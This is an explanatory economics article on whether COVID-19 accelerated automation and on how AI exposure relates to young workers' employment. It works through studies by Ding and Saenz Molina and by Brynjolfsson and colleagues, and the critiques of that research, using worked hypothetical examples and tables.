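Differences in jobs explain only part of the gaps in lost work between groups. The economists Cortes and Forsythe found that disadvantaged groups lost more work than other people in similar jobs, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Pandemic crisis has worsened job inequality, research finds*. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' method cannot detect this because it assigns everyone in an occupation the same risk.

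This example uses invented data on two groups of 100 workers to illustrate how a researcher could separate the two parts. Across both groups, 5% of office workers and 40% of restaurant workers lost their jobs.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 80 | 40 | |
| Restaurant workers | 20 | 60 | |
| Job losses expected from occupation | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Actual job losses | 9 | 29 | 20 |

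Differences in occupation account for 14 of the 20 points, and the other 6 arose between people in the same occupation. Those 6 points might reflect discrimination, or differences within broad occupational categories, such as group B working in restaurants that closed while group A worked in ones that sold takeaways. Discrimination may also have contributed to the 14 points, since employers may have kept members of group B out of office jobs before the pandemic.

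## Testing whether the pandemic sped up automation

A hotel that sent its desk clerks home in April 2020 could call them back when guests returned or replace them with check-in kiosks. Some economists expected many employers to choose the machines, a shift they called "forced automation". If they were right, some of the lost jobs would not return, and the people who had held them needed retraining more than furlough pay.

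### Why economists expected it

The risk of an outbreak made workers more expensive relative to machines, which do not catch viruses. Lockdowns and illness also left some busy employers short of staff, including meatpacking plants, which turned to slaughterhouse robots. In *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, Ding and Saenz Molina (2020) add that dismissing workers is usually costly, but an employer that has already laid off its staff can replace them with machines by not calling them back.

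A temporary risk can have a lasting effect. For example, at a hypothetical hotel, a kiosk that replaces one clerk costs $120,000, lasts four years and costs $10,000 a year to run. The clerk costs $36,000 a year, plus $6,000 in sick pay and closures in each year the virus is spreading.

| Cost over four years | Clerk | Kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| No virus | $144,000 | $160,000 |
| Virus for one year | $150,000 | $160,000 |
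| Virus for three years | $162,000 | $160,000 |

An owner who could replace a clerk with a kiosk buys one only if she expects the virus to last about three years. Running the kiosk then costs far less than employing a clerk, so she keeps it even if a vaccine arrives after six months. When it wears out, she goes back to a clerk unless kiosks have become cheaper or clerks more expensive. The amount of automation forced by the pandemic therefore depends on how long employers expected the virus to last and how close they already were to buying machines.

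There was also an argument against it. Firms that have lost their customers have little money for equipment and little need of it.

Earlier recessions gave economists reason to worry that the pandemic would speed up automation. Ding and Saenz Molina cite research by Nir Jaimovich, Henry Siu and others showing that almost all losses of routine jobs since the 1980s happened during recessions, and that employers largely replaced those workers with technology in the recoveries. Routine jobs are those in which people follow well-defined procedures, such as bookkeeping or assembly work.

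Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* used job advertisements from around the Great Recession of 2007–09 and found signs that recessions can speed up automation. Employers in the worst-hit cities raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and the gap lasted until at least the end of 2015. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* explains that most of the change came from firms raising requirements for occupations they already hired for, mainly routine ones. Among publicly traded companies, those that raised their requirements most also added most to their buildings and equipment. A firm that starts asking for bookkeepers with degrees while buying more equipment has probably changed how it does its bookkeeping.

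### An early estimate from household data

Ding and Saenz Molina looked for the same pattern in the first months of the pandemic.

1. They took the individual CPS records for January to August 2020 and counted the people employed in each occupation.
2. They gave each occupation a probability of automation from a well-known study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. In the early 2010s, AI experts had picked out some occupations that existing technology could take over completely. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to rate the others.
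3. They called an occupation "at risk" if its probability was 70% or more. Cashiers, waiters and receptionists are at risk by this rule, and nurses, plumbers and teachers are not.
4. They compared employment in each group with its level in January.

| Jobs (millions) | January | April | August | Change by April | Change by August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 61.3 | 47.9 | 56.0 | −21.9% | −8.7% |
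| Low risk | 91.1 | 81.4 | 87.1 | −10.6% | −4.4% |

The gap between the two groups was 11.3 percentage points in April and 4.2 in August. Ding and Saenz Molina multiplied 4.2% by the 61.3 million at-risk jobs to estimate that 2.6 million jobs had a higher risk of permanent automation. The estimate doesn't measure how many jobs had been automated.

They then ran a difference-in-differences regression on about 500 occupations:

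ln(employmentᵢₜ) = occupationᵢ + monthₜ + βₜ × at-riskᵢ + errorᵢₜ

The occupation term accounts for differences in size between occupations, and the month term removes changes common to all of them. βₜ is the extra change in at-risk occupations in month t. It was about 15% in April and 6% in August, and the August result was statistically weaker. These figures are larger than those in the table, probably because the regression weights small and large occupations equally.

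At-risk jobs were also more exposed to the pandemic itself. Workers could not do 77% of at-risk jobs from home, compared with 50% of low-risk jobs, and at-risk jobs were twice as likely to be in the worst-hit services. The researchers therefore compared at-risk and low-risk jobs within groups that faced similar conditions.

| Extra loss in at-risk jobs (percentage points) | April | August |
|---|---|---|
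| All jobs | 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Jobs that people cannot do from home | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| Worst-hit services | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Outside services, such as factories and building sites | 12.3 | 5.8 |

Most of the gap remained, and Ding and Saenz Molina gave a "tentative yes" to the question of whether COVID-19 had led to forced automation. But they changed one condition at a time, so some comparisons are odd. Waiters and nurses, for example, both work close to other people and can't work from home. Restaurants closed and hospitals didn't, so waiters lost far more jobs than nurses without a machine replacing any of them.

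The detailed results also suggest that some at-risk jobs were lost for reasons other than automation. School bus drivers were among the hardest-hit at-risk occupations, with employment down 58% in April and 56% in August. Schools were closed in April, and most pupils are on holiday every August. At-risk jobs in mining had fallen 43% by August, probably more because oil prices collapsed than because of new equipment.

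The gap was also much smaller when Frey and Osborne's probabilities were replaced with a simple division into routine and non-routine occupations. This counts against the hypothesis, because routine jobs are the ones that had disappeared in earlier recessions. The pandemic mainly hit service jobs that involve customers, many of which Frey and Osborne happen to rate as automatable.

Ding and Saenz Molina also found that the gap in August was 7.0 points for jobs held by minority workers and 1.9 points for those held by non-Hispanic white workers. They suggest that minority workers more often held the at-risk jobs that involved the most contact with other people and the least remote work. If so, exposure to the virus explains the difference at least as much as exposure to automation does.

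### What the Great Recession could and could not tell

To judge whether the losses would last, Ding and Saenz Molina repeated the comparison for the years around the previous recession.

| Change in employment | At risk | Low risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2010 | −9.7% | −0.4% | 9.3 points |
| 2007 to 2018 | +1.0% | +11.0% | 10.0 points |

They concluded that the losses had become largely permanent. More exactly, at-risk occupations had regained their lost jobs by 2018 but had not caught up with other occupations. The figures imply that both groups grew by 11–12% between 2010 and 2018, so the gap that opened in the recession stayed about the same.

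Automation is only one possible reason that at-risk occupations shrank. Typists (−62%) and telemarketers (−54%) were among those that shrank most, and technology is a plausible cause for both. But the group also includes bricklayers (−45%) and drywall installers (−26%), who lost work when the housing market crashed.

By the time the study came out, the gap had already shrunk by more than half in four months, whereas after the Great Recession it had not shrunk in eight years. Ding and Saenz Molina acknowledged that most of the 2020 losses would probably be temporary, but warned that a long economic crisis could change that.

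### What a proper test needs

Imagine three hotels that each had 100 guests and 10 desk clerks in January 2020, and 20 guests and 2 clerks in April.

| Two years later | Guests | Clerks | Kiosks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel that recovered | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Hotel that lost customers for good | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Hotel that automated | 100 | 6 | 4 |

Employment data for April cannot distinguish the three hotels. Two years later, employment data can distinguish the hotel that recovered, but the other two still look identical. Only data on guests and kiosks can show which of those two replaced its clerks. A convincing test of forced automation would therefore have four parts.

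1. Separate temporary layoffs from lasting losses. Ding and Saenz Molina counted a waiter waiting to be recalled as a lost job, although the CPS records who is on temporary layoff. They also counted as employed the many furloughed workers whom interviewers had wrongly recorded as absent from work.
2. Compare jobs that are alike in contact with customers, scope for remote work and essential status, all at the same time.
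3. Follow them for several years and compare the result with the trend before 2020, since at-risk occupations may have been falling behind anyway.
4. Find the machines. The researcher needs to know which employers bought equipment, and whether they then served as many customers with fewer staff than similar employers that did not buy.

The study's best example passes most of this test. In June 2020 the Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission permanently laid off 500 toll collectors after switching to cashless tolls in response to the virus. The machines are easy to identify, and cars still use the road. But the Commission might have gone cashless a few years later anyway, in which case the pandemic only brought the layoffs forward.

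### Jobs and pay after 2020

Chetty and colleagues found that in December 2021 job advertisements were about 20% above their pre-pandemic level, while low-wage employment was still below its pre-pandemic level. If employers had replaced low-paid staff with machines on a large scale, they would not have needed to advertise so many jobs when customers came back.

Unemployment records support the same conclusion. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of each occupation's workers who were claiming unemployment insurance, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could affect. In all five groups, claims rose sharply in 2020 and fell to a low point in early 2022. The paper did not use Frey and Osborne's scores, but the choice of score matters little here because every group recovered.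 The records leave out people who ran out of benefits or retired early.

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had expected the pandemic to hurt low-paid workers. By 2023 he had changed his mind because employers were competing fiercely to hire them, according to the Chicago Fed's *Covid-19, Job Automation and Displacement, and Their Impacts on the Labor Force* (2023). At the same event Kristen Broady, an economist at the bank, argued that the pandemic had accelerated automation, citing self-checkout kiosks and cleaning robots. Both views can be true, since a supermarket can install kiosks and still be short of staff.

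*The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) uses CPS wage data to measure how the competition affected pay. It compares the 10th percentile, the wage that one worker in ten earns less than, with the 90th. Wages adjusted for inflation jumped at every level in spring 2020, largely because of the composition effect. From then until mid-2023, the 10th percentile held steady while the 90th fell by about 8 percentage points. That left the 10th percentile 7.8% above its January 2020 level.

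The gap between the two widened by 28.6 log points over the four decades to 2019. (Log points are close to percentages when changes are small.) It then narrowed by 8.6 log points in about three and a half years, undoing roughly a third of the increase.

Autor, Dube and McGrew concluded that low-paid workers had become more willing to leave for better pay, which forced employers to compete for them. Workers who changed jobs accounted for all of the narrowing of the pay gap, and pay at the bottom rose more in states where employers had more trouble finding staff. Minimum wages do not explain the increase, since pay at the bottom rose just as steeply in the 21 states that had not set a minimum above the federal one.

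Fast wage growth alone does not rule out automation, because pay also rises when fewer people want to work. Autor noted that baby boomers were retiring and that immigration had fallen before the pandemic. But total employment had recovered by mid-2022, employers were advertising many jobs, and pay was rising for the lowest-paid workers. Together, these facts are very hard to reconcile with machines replacing workers on a large scale. Higher wages may have made machines more attractive to employers later, as in the hotel example.

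The gains have mostly lasted. Dube extended the figures to November 2025 in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* and found that pay at the bottom was still higher relative to the middle and top than before the pandemic. Adjusting for workers' age, education and sex made the result stronger. But real pay at the bottom hardly grew in 2025.

### Counting the machines

Industrial robots are the easiest machines to count. US firms installed 38,400 in 2025, 12% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026). The federation's preliminary release in June, *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), called this a return, so growth had been below 10% for at least a year. If the pandemic boosted robot sales, it did not start a steady boom.

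Robot installations are also small compared with the job losses. If each new robot replaced five workers, a generous guess because some robots replace older robots, a year's installations would eliminate 192,000 jobs. At that rate, it would take more than 13 years to reach the 2.6 million jobs that Ding and Saenz Molina thought were in danger.

Robot orders have grown faster recently. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* that North American firms ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 24.8% more than a year earlier, citing the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. Makers of car parts ordered 90% more, and makers of semiconductors and electronics 98% more. Jeff Burnstein, the association's president, told a conference in Beijing that orders had risen 6.6% in the first three quarters of 2025, which he did not consider explosive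 growth, according to a Chinese transcript in 华尔街见闻's *美国自动化促进协会主席谈北美机器人趋势* (2026).

The surge does not fit the idea that the pandemic forced businesses to automate. It came about six years after the first lockdowns, and the buyers were factories that make car parts and chips, not the restaurants and hotels that the virus had closed.

Robot counts can show that factories did not rush to automate, but they are only a partial test because they leave out check-in kiosks, ordering apps and call-centre software. Those technologies are the most likely to have replaced the service workers, such as hotel staff, who lost jobs in 2020. To measure them, a researcher would need a survey of what businesses bought or records of their spending on software and equipment.

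### The forecast of 85 million displaced jobs

The most widely quoted prediction of pandemic automation came from the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, which estimated that by 2025 a new division of labour between people and machines might displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million across 15 industries and 26 economies. Two years earlier, according to the NZ Herald, the Forum had predicted 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created, so the expected net gain had shrunk from 58 million to 12 million.

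The estimate came from a survey of employers, about half of whom were preparing to automate some work (World Economic Forum, 2020). The employers expected roles that were becoming redundant to fall from 15.4% to 9% of their workforce, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%. The Forum extrapolated its estimate from these shares.

The shares alone do not give a net gain in jobs. Redundant roles shrink by 6.4 percentage points and emerging ones grow by 5.7, so if the total number of workers stayed the same, 85 million displaced jobs would correspond to about 76 million new ones. To get 97 million new jobs from the same shares, the workforce would have to grow by about 7% in five years. The projected net gain therefore depends on a further assumption, such as workforce growth or the weight given to each country.

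The forecast's date has passed, but nobody can say whether it came true, because no statistical agency counts jobs displaced by a shift in the division of labour. The total would not show up in other statistics either. Spread over five years, 85 million jobs is 17 million a year across 26 economies, while employers in the United States alone hired more than 5 million people in a single month in 2026. Employers' records also often look the same whether a job disappeared through automation, a merger or a fall in sales.

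A forecast is much easier to check if it names an occupation, a country and a published statistic. The Forum listed roles it expected to shrink, including data entry clerks, bookkeepers and factory workers. If it had also published expected numbers for those roles by country, anyone could now compare the forecasts with official employment figures.

### How well exposure scores predict job loss

Ding and Saenz Molina relied on one set of automation scores, but such scores differ widely. Frey and Osborne found that 47% of US employment was at high risk. A study by Melanie Arntz and colleagues, which used an international survey of adults' skills, found 9%, as Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) note in a preprint. The published version, *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025), tested 12 such scores against records of who had become unemployed.

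Most earlier studies had compared scores with employment or wages. Those can mislead, because an occupation can grow while many of its workers lose their jobs to newcomers with different skills. Among computer workers in Nebraska, for example, unemployment and the occupation's share of employment rose together. Frank, Ahn and Moro instead used monthly records from every state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020, which list each claimant's most recent occupation. They calculated

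unemployment risk = claimants / (claimants + employed workers)

for each occupation group, state and month. If a state has 950 people working in sales and 50 former sales workers claiming benefits, the risk for sales is 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

They then measured how much of the variation in this risk each score explains, from 0% for a score with no predictive value to 100% for one that predicts every difference between occupations, states and months.

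| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's score alone | 0.1% |
| Computer use alone | 1.3% |
| Arntz and colleagues' score alone (the best) | 10.7% |
| All 12 scores together | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| The same, plus all 12 scores | 75.5% |

Frey and Osborne's score explained almost nothing over the decade, yet occupations it rates as at risk lost jobs at twice the rate of others in April 2020. The two results are not strictly comparable because they use different outcomes and levels of detail. The most likely explanation is that in 2020 the score picked out jobs that involve serving customers in person, which was a handicap for reasons unrelated to technology. Similarly, computer use was associated with lower unemployment risk in 2020, perhaps because people who use computers could work from home.

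Frank, Ahn and Moro interpret the extra 18 points that the scores add to the last row as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they say their study does not establish cause. The result is weaker than it looks even as prediction, because the 140,274 observations cover only 22 broad occupation groups, so each score amounts to little more than 22 numbers. A regression on 12 columns of random numbers would explain, on average, 12/21 or 57% of the differences between 22 groups.

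The researchers tested their model on data held back from training. That test is less useful if the held-back months come from the same 22 groups, because the model has already learned which groups have high unemployment. For example, construction workers often claim benefits because building stops in winter and in recessions. A score that rates construction as exposed to robots will seem to predict unemployment there, even if building firms have no robots.

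Two changes would make the test harder to pass. Researchers could train the model on 21 groups and predict the one left out, repeating this for each group. They could also track each occupation over time to see whether its unemployment risk rises after employers adopt the technology. This would require yearly data on how much each occupation uses the technology, because fixed scores can't show changes in use.

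The scores may be better at predicting how jobs change than whether they disappear. Frank, Ahn and Moro tracked the skills required in about 700 detailed occupations, using successive editions of O\*NET. Adding the 12 scores increased the explained variation in skill change by 61%, and the sample of 700 occupations makes this result much less likely to be due to chance. However, O\*NET updates each occupation only about once every five years, which is too slow to show what employers did during the pandemic.

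## Measuring AI's effect on young workers after the pandemic

US payrolls had only just recovered from the pandemic when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Such chatbots can draft text and write computer code, tasks that employers often give to recent graduates. Three Stanford University economists used ADP's payroll records to examine whether young people's employment was suffering. According to the August 2026 revision of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. They present this gap as a pattern in the data, not an estimate of AI's effect. Much of the debate since has been about how much of the gap AI caused.

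### From payroll records to a 19% gap

The researchers got from individual payroll records to the headline figure in five steps.

1. They kept only firms that appear in ADP's data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that companies joining or leaving ADP could not change the totals. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers.
2. They used ADP's own system for matching over 7,000 job titles to official occupation codes. About 30% of workers had no job title on file. Where possible, the researchers took the occupation from another month of the same worker's records, and they left out the rest.
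3. They gave each occupation an exposure score. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rate how far such models could affect each task in O\*NET, and had checked the ratings against human ones.
4. They sorted occupations into five groups by score. The least exposed group includes cleaners, dishwashers and plumbers, the middle one includes nurses and lorry drivers, and the most exposed one includes software developers.
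5. For each age band and exposure group, they divided the number of workers in each month by the number in November 2022.

The table shows the result for every 1,000 workers aged 22–25 in November 2022.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | 0.89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 430 | 473 | 1.10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 |

Among young workers, employment fell 11% in the jobs exposed to AI and grew 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35–49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

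The 19% compares the 507 exposed jobs with the 627 there would be if they had grown by 10%, as the less exposed jobs did. It is not the share of young people who lost work. The comparison assumes that total employment of young people would have risen by 10%, although employment at these firms rose by only 6% across all ages. Some of those who could not find an exposed job probably took a less exposed one, which raises the figure used for comparison. If 40 of the 1,000 had moved from exposed to less exposed jobs, the ratios would be 0.93 and 1.09, and the measured gap would be 15% with no fall in total employment.

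How the researchers handled missing job titles also affects the size of the gap, but not the pattern. In the most exposed group, young people's employment fell by 12% when the researchers filled in the missing titles, which is their preferred method, and by 8% when they did not.

### Why 13% and 19% measure different things

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16%. Both figures come from a regression that compares young workers within the same firm, so they do not form a single series with the 19% figure, which is the simple ratio above. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that the gap on the simple ratio was 15% with data to July 2025 and 19% with data to June 2026.

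The regression is

ln(expected headcount) = firm-and-group term + firm-and-month term + γ

The first term accounts for how many people a firm usually employs in each exposure group. The second removes effects shared by all the firm's young staff in a given month, such as those of a fall in sales. γ is the remaining change in an exposure group relative to the least exposed one. If a bank cuts its exposed young staff from 100 to 80 and its other young staff from 100 to 90, the estimate is 80 / 90, a relative fall of 11%.

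In the 2026 revision, the researchers improved the matching of occupations and filled in missing ones. The simple comparison still showed the same broad pattern, but the within-firm estimate was more sensitive to these changes.

| Fall relative to the least exposed group, ages 22–25 | Second most exposed group | Most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| First version, data to July 2025 | 10.5 log points | 11.7 log points |
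| Same rules for choosing firms, data to June 2026 | 12.8 log points | 5.3 log points |
| Looser rules, data to June 2026 | 11.3 log points | 6.8 log points |

On the old measure, the estimate for the most exposed jobs has more than halved, and under the original rules it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall is now larger in the second most exposed group, but if exposure to AI were the cause, it should be largest in the most exposed jobs.

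Much of the simple gap therefore seems to arise because exposed young people work at firms that have hired fewer young people in every kind of job. High interest rates could explain that, but so could AI. If a software company needs fewer junior staff because of AI and nearly all its staff are in exposed jobs, the firm-and-month term absorbs most of the effect.

### The pandemic boom and its unwinding

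To see what happened before ChatGPT, the researchers built a second panel from firms present since January 2018 and compared the employment of young people in the most and least exposed groups.

| | Position of the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 (baseline) |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | about −17 points |

The 2020 rise in employment in AI-exposed jobs was largely relative. Hotels and restaurants laid off cleaners and dishwashers while office staff worked from home, so employment in exposed jobs rose compared with other jobs even where nobody was hiring. This relative employment then fell 30 points from its peak, and 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain. A study that started in mid-2020 would count all 30 as a decline.

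Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the other 17 points need a different explanation. If employers had only been reversing a pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, when exposed jobs had returned to their pre-pandemic level, but it continued for more than three years.

The same figures may also show one long decline that began before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs' share fell by about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and November 2022 and by about 0.4 points a month afterwards. The decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared, so its earlier cause may have continued. A pandemic correction alone does not easily explain this, since a correction should slow as it nears its end. A lasting cause that predates ChatGPT could explain it, as could a new cause that happened to take over at a similar pace.

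### How one cut in hiring can produce years of decline

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI tools, argue that a general hiring slowdown would reduce employment most among workers aged 22–25 even if employers treated all ages alike. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off. A year later, the 25-year-olds have left the youngest band, no new 22-year-olds have replaced them, and the band is 25% smaller. Older bands stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

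A milder but longer-lasting version of this example shows why the gap might keep growing. An employer that used to hire 100 people aged 22 each year cuts that to 80 and keeps it there.

| Year | Hired at 22 | Workers aged 22–25 | Change from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | |
| 1 | 80 | 380 | −5% |
| 2 | 80 | 360 | −10% |
| 3 | 80 | 340 | −15% |
| 4 | 80 | 320 | −20% |
| 5 | 80 | 320 | −20% |

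The employer made a single cut, yet employment in the youngest band fell for four years. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat as evidence against a temporary economic cause. The example weakens that argument if hiring stayed low, as it has in the United States. Real workers change jobs and join at other ages, so actual employment would settle sooner than in the table. If a one-off cut in 2022 is the cause, the gap should therefore stop widening around the end of 2026. The Stanford researchers publish updated results every month, so readers can check this.

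Their data on hires and departures partly support the critics' account. Departures fell at least as much among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the employment gap comes from weaker hiring, not layoffs. But a uniform slowdown cannot explain why hiring fell more in exposed jobs. The gap in hiring rates between the two groups opened after 2022, and a similar gap in employment appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree.

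Job advertisements provide some evidence against the claim that AI replaces beginners in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior jobs had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that those for junior jobs stabilised faster.

### Interest rates and the question of timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that the decline began too soon for AI to have caused it. By June 2023, nearly half the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened. OpenAI had first let companies build the model behind ChatGPT into their own systems only that March, and it didn't launch a business version until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

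Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed group are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% of the least exposed group. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. They add that advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

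The Stanford researchers partly conceded the point about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). When they controlled for changes at each firm, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, since companies had had time to adopt it by then. The 19% gap starts in November 2022, so it includes more than a year of decline that may have had little to do with AI.

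They disagree about interest rates. Using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes, they found that AI-exposed occupations were, on average, less sensitive than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. The next table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed jobs changes with different controls. It covers November 2022 to June 2026 and uses the panel that starts in 2018.

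| Controls | Gap, ages 22–25 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote work together | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates makes no difference, but the control may be poor. The estimates it relies on come from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish between young and old workers. They capture the effect of expensive mortgages on builders better than the effect of cautious investors on software firms.

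Frank and colleagues, who measured unemployment claims by occupation, reached the opposite conclusion. Their model let the effect of AI exposure on the risk of unemployment vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposure appeared to have a large extra effect after ChatGPT's release when the model left out this link, and the effect was no longer significant when the link was included. The result is a good warning about confounders, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. There is only one national interest rate, so anything else that rose in 2022 and stayed high would fit the model about as well.

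A third estimate falls in between. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau study by Tucker, found that industries with high AI exposure are not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Such changes might still explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025.

Whatever is holding back young workers is not confined to programming. Dropping computer occupations from the Stanford data barely changes the estimated gap, and dropping technology firms reduces it only slightly. These checks test whether the gap reflects other pressures on technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic. A US tax rule that took effect in 2022 also required firms to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once.

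### Education: a confounder or part of the effect?

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree reduces the gap from 18 points to 9. In the panel that starts in 2021, the estimate falls further, from 19 points to 6, and is no longer statistically significant.

Whether to control for education depends on why it matters for employment. School and university closures in the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, or employers may have cut graduate hiring for reasons unrelated to technology. In either case, education is a confounder, and the smaller estimate, which controls for it, is better. But language models are good at the formal, written knowledge that universities teach. If employers need fewer graduates for that reason, the degree requirement is part of how AI affects employment, and controlling for it removes some of the effect being measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues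 therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

The data are little help in choosing between them, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. The researchers therefore had no mostly graduate, low-exposure occupation to compare with, say, young accountants, and could make only partial comparisons.

- In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure made much less difference than in the main results. This suggests a weak market for graduates in general.
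- In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones, and the pattern extends to workers up to age 30. A weak graduate market cannot explain this.

The second result is the better evidence of an AI effect, because the shortage of graduate jobs did not affect clerks and receptionists without degrees. Remote work might still explain some of the result.

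### Jobs where AI replaces tasks and jobs where it assists

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, so the Stanford researchers also used Anthropic's published index of what people do with its chatbot, Claude. The index matches conversations to O\*NET tasks and classifies each conversation as automation, where the user hands over the task, or augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude.

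The researchers entered automation, augmentation and total use of Claude into one regression. Among workers aged 22–25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The other two measures had no clear effect. The link with automation weakened with age and was close to zero for people over 50. Among workers over 40, augmentation was associated with growth about 2 points faster. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

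But most of the usage data come from 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline, so causation could run the other way. If a firm stopped hiring juniors in 2022, its remaining staff might later have started giving routine tasks to a chatbot. The index also covers only one company's products, and employment no longer varies consistently with augmentation as measured in the index's more recent releases.

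The decline in exposed jobs was also steepest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This may reflect the kinds of firms in those states as much as the use of AI. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. ADP's files do not name its clients, so the Stanford researchers could not make this comparison. Frank and colleagues describe the closest existing study, which compared firms that advertise for generative-AI staff with firms that do not. From 2023, junior employment fell at the firms that advertise for these staff relative to the others. But junior employment overall had already flattened in mid-2022.

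### A much smaller gap in the national survey

The household survey behind the unemployment rate, the CPS, is too small to check these results reliably. It typically includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22–25 each month, and its estimates of their number often jump by 20% or more. The Dallas Fed used it to study the same question, and the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* reports a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. Their employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labour force, and less because of layoffs. The effect on total unemployment has been slight.

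The American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger yearly survey by the Census Bureau, allows a better check. In the ADP data, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the ACS, it fell 1.9 points behind among full-time employees, with a range from 5.9 points behind to 2.0 points ahead, so there may have been no gap.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share, ACS | Gap, ADP (points) | Gap, ACS (points) |
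|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which account for a larger share of young workers in ADP than in the ACS. Giving each sector its ACS share of young workers would reduce the average ADP gap only from about 13 points to 11, so most of the disagreement lies within sectors, above all in education, health and public administration.

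Part of the discrepancy with ADP may come from the ACS itself. The Census Bureau changed the population figures behind its weights for 2024 and advised against comparing totals across years, but this test requires such comparisons. Counting respondents without weights widens the ACS gap from 1.9 points to 4.2, still less than a third of ADP's figure. Young people may also have moved to firms outside the ADP panel, such as new small businesses. Applying the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs probably overstates the problem considerably.

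### Hiring records and graduates' careers

Tucker's Census Bureau study uses government records that link employers to their staff. These records cover far more of the economy than ADP's data, but they list workers' industries, not their occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22–24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appeared in most sectors.

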